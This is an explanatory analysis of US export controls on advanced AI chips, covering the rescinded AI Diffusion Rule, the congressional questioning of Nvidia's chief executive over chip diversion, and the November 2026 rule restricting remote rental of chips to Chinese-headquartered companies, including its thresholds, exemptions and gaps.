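The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule on November 19, 2026, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule mainly about rented computing. BIS's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with writing the rule.

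The headquarters rule survived the rescission. BIS wrote in the preamble that "at present" a license is required to supply advanced chips to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country, but it cited no paragraph of the EAR for this. It called the new control on data centers a "logical extension" of that requirement. In May, BIS had said that the requirement for ".a" chips was in § 742.6(a)(6)(iii)(A). The November rule removed the worldwide requirement from § 742.6 and added a new one to subparagraph (1) of the same paragraph, for five countries at high risk of diversion. The headquarters requirement is therefore probably still in § 742.6, next to the destination-based ones.

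In the same preamble, BIS wrote that the AI Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced". Six months earlier, it had said that it was enforcing a requirement in one of that rule's paragraphs. The two statements are compatible if the requirement counts as part of the 2023 rule despite its location, as BIS had argued in May.

The rescission also left one part of the AI Diffusion Rule in place. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, BIS kept the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips. The headquarters rule can therefore still apply to a chip that never passed through the United States.

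### Penalties and investigations

Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, a willful violation of the EAR can bring a criminal fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison. BIS can also impose civil penalties of up to $300,000 per violation, before adjustment for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. For AI servers, the second limit is the relevant one, since an unlicensed order worth $100 million could bring a penalty of up to $200 million. BIS can also bar a company from exporting, which might be worse for a server maker than the fine.

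By early June 2026, Trump officials were looking into whether companies had used the year of confusion to ship Blackwell chips to Chinese firms in places such as Singapore and Malaysia. Neither Hawkins nor Freifeld and Potkin mention any company that BIS had penalized under the headquarters rule. BIS may have done so, but an article about whether the rule was in force would probably mention such a case. To penalize sales made before May 31, 2026, BIS would also have to contend with its own 2025 announcement.

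Congress has focused on Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that bought Nvidia chips. When the Senate Banking Committee questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, on December 3, 2026, senators of both parties asked about smuggling, the sales to Megaspeed, and Huang's undisclosed relationship with a former Megaspeed executive, Alice Huang (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). US officials and lawmakers have raised suspicions that she has ties to Chinese intelligence. Jensen Huang disputes that she is a Chinese asset, PBS News reported on the day of his testimony.

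In his opening statement, the committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, spoke of "troubling reports" of smuggling into China, diversion to Chinese-owned companies, and Chinese developers' remote use of chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. Of these, only diversion to Chinese-owned companies clearly falls under the headquarters rule. Smuggling into China violates the destination-based requirement, and remote use generally needed no license until November 2026. Whether Megaspeed is a headquarters case depends on who ultimately controlled the company when Nvidia sold to it and where the chips ended up. Scott described the hearing as the start of a "quest for facts", and his statement made no finding against Megaspeed or Nvidia.

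Huang told Scott, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) described this as Huang's first acknowledgment that Nvidia's advanced chips had been smuggled to China. Huang maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls and was strengthening its safeguards. Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, accused Huang of having "repeatedly lied to the American people" to justify chip sales to China. A Justice Department official has said the department has no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia.

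Two days before the hearing, House lawmakers had questioned Huang behind closed doors for more than 11 hours. *'Troubling and potentially telling'* (Gioino, 2026) reports Huang's defense that Nvidia did not know. Knowledge under the EAR covers more than certainty, so a government warning could seriously weaken that defense. Members of both parties have asked for evidence of what the Commerce Department told Nvidia about Megaspeed, and a Republican senator has demanded the department's letters to the company. The Banking Committee has authorized a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick if he does not appear voluntarily on December 17.

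## Renting chips abroad and the November 2026 rule

Until November 2026, a company in Beijing that was unlikely to get a license to buy A100s could legally rent thousands of them in Malaysia. In January 2009, BIS advised that providing computing capacity over a network is not subject to the EAR. It reaffirmed that position in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley.

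### Why renting was not an export

BIS has long treated an export as handing something over. Examples in Wiley's alert include shipping hardware out of the country, transferring software code abroad and making software available for download there. BIS did not consider it an export if a foreign customer only logged in to a program on a US server and received no code, license key or controlled technology.

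A customer renting AI chips uploads its data and training program, the chips run the program, and the customer downloads the finished model. The chips stay with the company that owns them, so under the usual interpretation, the headquarters rule didn't apply to the customers renting them.

### How much Chinese developers rented

When BIS announced the new rule, it did not say how much computing was at issue (EconoTimes, *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad*, 2026). Press reports suggest it was a lot, much of it in Malaysia. In *AI: Threading the US/China Needle, Without Jensen*, Parekh (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal investigation that described giant Malaysian data centers as a key source of Nvidia computing for China's leading AI companies. Parekh argues that this arrangement was mostly the US government's choice, made for good reasons.

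Moonshot, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, was one developer that drew the US government's attention. After it released Kimi K3, a US agency began mapping how Chinese companies legally rent Nvidia chips overseas, Stanciuc reported in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (August 2026).

In November, Chinese companies hurried to reserve more capacity abroad before the rules changed, according to a Reuters report summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (2026). Citing three unnamed people, Reuters reported that one major Chinese cloud provider had discussed locking in capacity abroad and that smaller labs were considering it in Southeast Asia. The rush suggests that the companies had a use for the chips, but the report doesn't show how many they wanted.

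The only large figure for the size of the Chinese rental business comes from after the rule took effect. The research firm SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers or suppliers delayed or cancelled, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). This is a rough guide at best, because some of those deals may still go ahead and SemiAnalysis sells data on the industry.

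Rental prices moved much less. Stan (2026), in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms*, reports that the price of renting a B300, one of Nvidia's newest chips, had fallen about 7 percent in a month. Perhaps other customers rented most of the freed capacity. It is also too early to judge the effect on prices, since data centers that already serve Chinese customers have until February 2027 to get a license.

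### The new control on data centers

The November rule added § 744.24 to the EAR. It regulates the chips that the data center rents out but doesn't make renting an export, which is why Wiley's alert describes it as narrowing BIS's old position without entirely overturning it.

Throughout the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security writes "Super Intelligence", or "SI", instead of the usual "artificial intelligence", or "AI", so an "advanced SI semiconductor" is an advanced AI chip. A footnote attributes the term to Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*.

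Under § 744.24, a seller needs a license if it knows that its chips will go into a data center that provides a "significant" volume of computing to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a D:5 country. The test is where the customers are based, and the data center can be anywhere, although Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, describes the rule as a restriction on data centers in embargoed countries. The rule also covers indirect access, so a Chinese company can't avoid it just by renting through a reseller in Singapore.

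A volume is significant if it exceeds 12,000,000 aggregate TPP, the combined processing performance of the chips. With the A100's TPP of 4,992, the calculation is:

12,000,000 ÷ 4,992 ≈ 2,403.8

A data center can therefore provide Chinese companies with up to 2,403 A100s, or about 300 servers with eight chips each, without crossing the threshold. It takes far fewer of the newer chips to cross it. The H200 has a TPP of about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them are enough.

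An operator can't stay under the threshold by spreading chips across several connected buildings. Morrison Foerster explains that BIS adds up the computing in "linked data centers", meaning facilities that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. The firm suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing they provide to Chinese customers from the rest.

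The control also applies after the sale. If a Norwegian data center buys 5,000 A100s for European customers and two years later rents them all to a company in Shanghai, the data center needs a license for the change of use. The original seller did nothing wrong if it knew of no such plan. A later owner that had no part in the original sale would also need a license to rent the chips out this way. Building the chips into a foreign-made product does not avoid the requirement, because § 744.24 has no minimum level of US content, according to Morrison Foerster.

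Data centers that were already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have not changed their use, so BIS wrote a separate provision for them. They must get a license within 90 days, by February 17, 2027, or "face future export restrictions". BIS seems to be threatening their supply of new chips, since the provision doesn't require them to switch off the old ones. Shipments that were already on their way when the rule took effect have a conditional 30-day grace period.

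The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) will review applications case by case. This is more lenient than the presumption of denial it kept in January 2026 for Chinese-owned companies that want to buy chips for their own data centers abroad. One plausible reason is that a company from another country that rents out chips can cut off a Chinese customer, so BIS can attach conditions to a license and expect that company to enforce them.

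No license is needed for "commercial recommender systems", which choose the products or posts that an online shop or social media company shows its users. BIS considers them less of a threat to national security than training or running advanced AI models.

### Five countries with their own license requirement

The same rule requires a license to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who the data center's customers are. The Bureau of Industry and Security said it chose these countries because they present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The Secretary of Commerce can add other countries.

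Buyers with a headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from the license requirement as long as someone files the required reports, which are monthly according to Stan (2026), *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. BIS has required a license for buyers in Singapore with a Chinese parent since 2023, and since November 2026 it has also used headquarters to exempt buyers there with an American parent. A Singaporean company could previously buy freely in its own country but now needs a license.

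The exclusion applies only to the five-country requirement, not to § 744.24, which is separate. An American cloud company can put A100s in Malaysia without a license unless the seller knows that the company will rent 2,404 of them to a customer in Beijing.

BIS also threatened governments that tolerate evasion. The Commerce Department will consider import restrictions, new license requirements for chips, or a lower status in the US export control system for their countries. Singapore could lose its place in A:6, the second tier of US partners.

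### Does the rule still leave too much open?

Neither new requirement does much to stop people who are willing to lie on the paperwork. In the SemiAnalysis article *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. If each chip draws one to two kilowatts, including its share of the power for the server and cooling, that is roughly 750,000 to 1.5 million chips.

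Part of their evidence is public. China reports importing 75 times more servers by value from Taiwan than Taiwan reports sending to China. Some mismatch is normal because China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records where it shipped them. A Taiwanese server that goes through Malaysia therefore counts as trade between Taiwan and China only in China's figures. But Nanos and colleagues also calculate average prices of $350,000 to $450,000 for servers in the Malaysian and Indonesian trade data, which is far too much for ordinary servers.

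I expect some of those machines were smuggled, but we can't tell from the prices alone which chips are inside or whether anyone had a license.

The 1.5-gigawatt estimate also draws on private data that SemiAnalysis sells to subscribers.

The license requirement for Malaysia and Indonesia is a direct response to that route. Nanos and colleagues believe, however, that the largest source is chips reexported from the United States. A license requirement for Malaysia won't stop a buyer who falsely claims the chips are going to Texas.

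A Chinese company could also split its work by renting 2,000 A100s from each of five unconnected data centers, none of which would reach the threshold. This would work poorly for training one large model, because the chips have to exchange results constantly, and connecting the sites well enough might turn them into linked data centers. The company could still run a finished model this way, since each user's question can go to a different site. According to AIAIAI.FYI, SemiAnalysis expects that Chinese labs may train their models in China and run them overseas.

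The recommender exemption is also hard to police, because the chips that rank videos can train a language model too, and a data center operator doesn't necessarily know which its tenant is doing. A tenant that switches to training language models loses the exemption, but the switch is hard to detect. Without the exemption, though, BIS would have to process license applications for shopping apps.

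Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies may also legally build data centers in the United States and use them from abroad. Section 744.24 applies to exports, reexports and transfers within foreign countries, so it doesn't cover chips that stay in the United States. But the US government can inspect data centers there, which it can't easily do in Johor.

### Costs for sellers and allied countries

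Sellers have gone further than the rule requires. Two people told CNBC that companies selling Nvidia chips now refuse to supply "neoclouds", firms that rent out AI computing, if any of the capacity will go to Chinese companies. Stan contrasts this with Nvidia's earlier limit, which ruled out customers that rented more than half their chips to Chinese firms. A neocloud with one small Chinese customer may now be unable to buy chips even though it is well within the law.

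The disruption has spread to orders and loans. The Korean outlet Chosun Biz, cited by Nanos and colleagues, reported that Nvidia told the manufacturers of its AI servers to stop sending them to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. Dell and Supermicro have reportedly told customers in the region that their existing orders can't ship, and lenders have frozen financing for related projects. These are early reports, and some shipments may resume once sellers get licenses.

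A longer-term objection is that refusing customers pushes them toward Chinese chips. A Malaysian company that can't rely on Nvidia for supply has a reason to consider Chinese suppliers, and a Chinese lab that has to train its models in China gives those suppliers more business. This would undercut the aim of "promoting the global adoption of American technology", which the Bureau of Industry and Security repeated when it announced the rule.

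So far there is more evidence of Nvidia chips being resold than of buyers abandoning them. Stan reports that thousands of B300s have gone up for sale, many of them originally meant for data centers serving Chinese firms, and that Asian operators are courting American customers. But a few weeks is too short to judge the objection, because a data center that has already bought Nvidia servers is unlikely to replace them by the end of the year.

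### Were earlier deployments legal?

The rule also makes assertions about the legal status of data centers that served Chinese companies before November 2026, which Morrison Foerster calls "significant but contestable". An operator accused of breaking the old rules would have an obvious defense, because BIS itself said in its 2009 and 2014 opinions that providing computing capacity was outside the EAR.

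The opinions were about the service, so that defense doesn't excuse an unlicensed sale of chips to a company that turns out to have a Chinese parent.

BIS has also drawn criticism for how it made the rule. It issued the 132-page rule as an "interim final rule", which took effect without prior notice and comment. Such rules are often for emergencies, according to the American Action Forum, a nonprofit. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS," in response to news that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written this one.

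*Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls the rule the first policy response to the scandal over Jensen Huang. The scandal may have affected the timing, but work on the problem had started earlier. *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers*, from Tom's Hardware, had reported that industry might see a draft as soon as September. That makes it harder to justify the rule as an emergency measure. But a long public consultation would have given Chinese companies more time to reserve capacity, which they were already trying to do. Companies can still comment until January 19, 2027, and Morrison Foerster identifies the threshold and the method of adding up linked sites as issues to raise.

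### Congress, Beijing and the effect on Chinese developers

Congress may go further with the Remote Access Security Act, which would bring remote access under export control law, so that BIS would no longer have to regulate it through the sale or use of chips. Chinese companies feared that the Huang scandal would help the bill, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of a Reuters report. If the bill doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

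Democrats will then control both chambers of Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) lists Nvidia and chips among the subjects that lawmakers have promised to investigate. Republicans have been pressing Nvidia too, so the new majority will probably change how Congress treats the Trump administration more than how it views chip sales to China.

China's Commerce Ministry warned on November 17 that it would take countermeasures if the United States acted unilaterally, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer has defended the rule as a way to "close off indirect access", citing smuggling and remote use.

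The controls' effect on Chinese developers is hard to measure because for four years the developers could rent abroad the chips they couldn't buy. A strong Chinese model from that period, such as Moonshot's Kimi K3, is so only weak evidence that chip controls don't work. The effect will remain hard to measure under the new rule, since § 744.24 allows licenses and lets Moonshot rent up to 2,403 A100s at a time from data centers that have no other Chinese customers.
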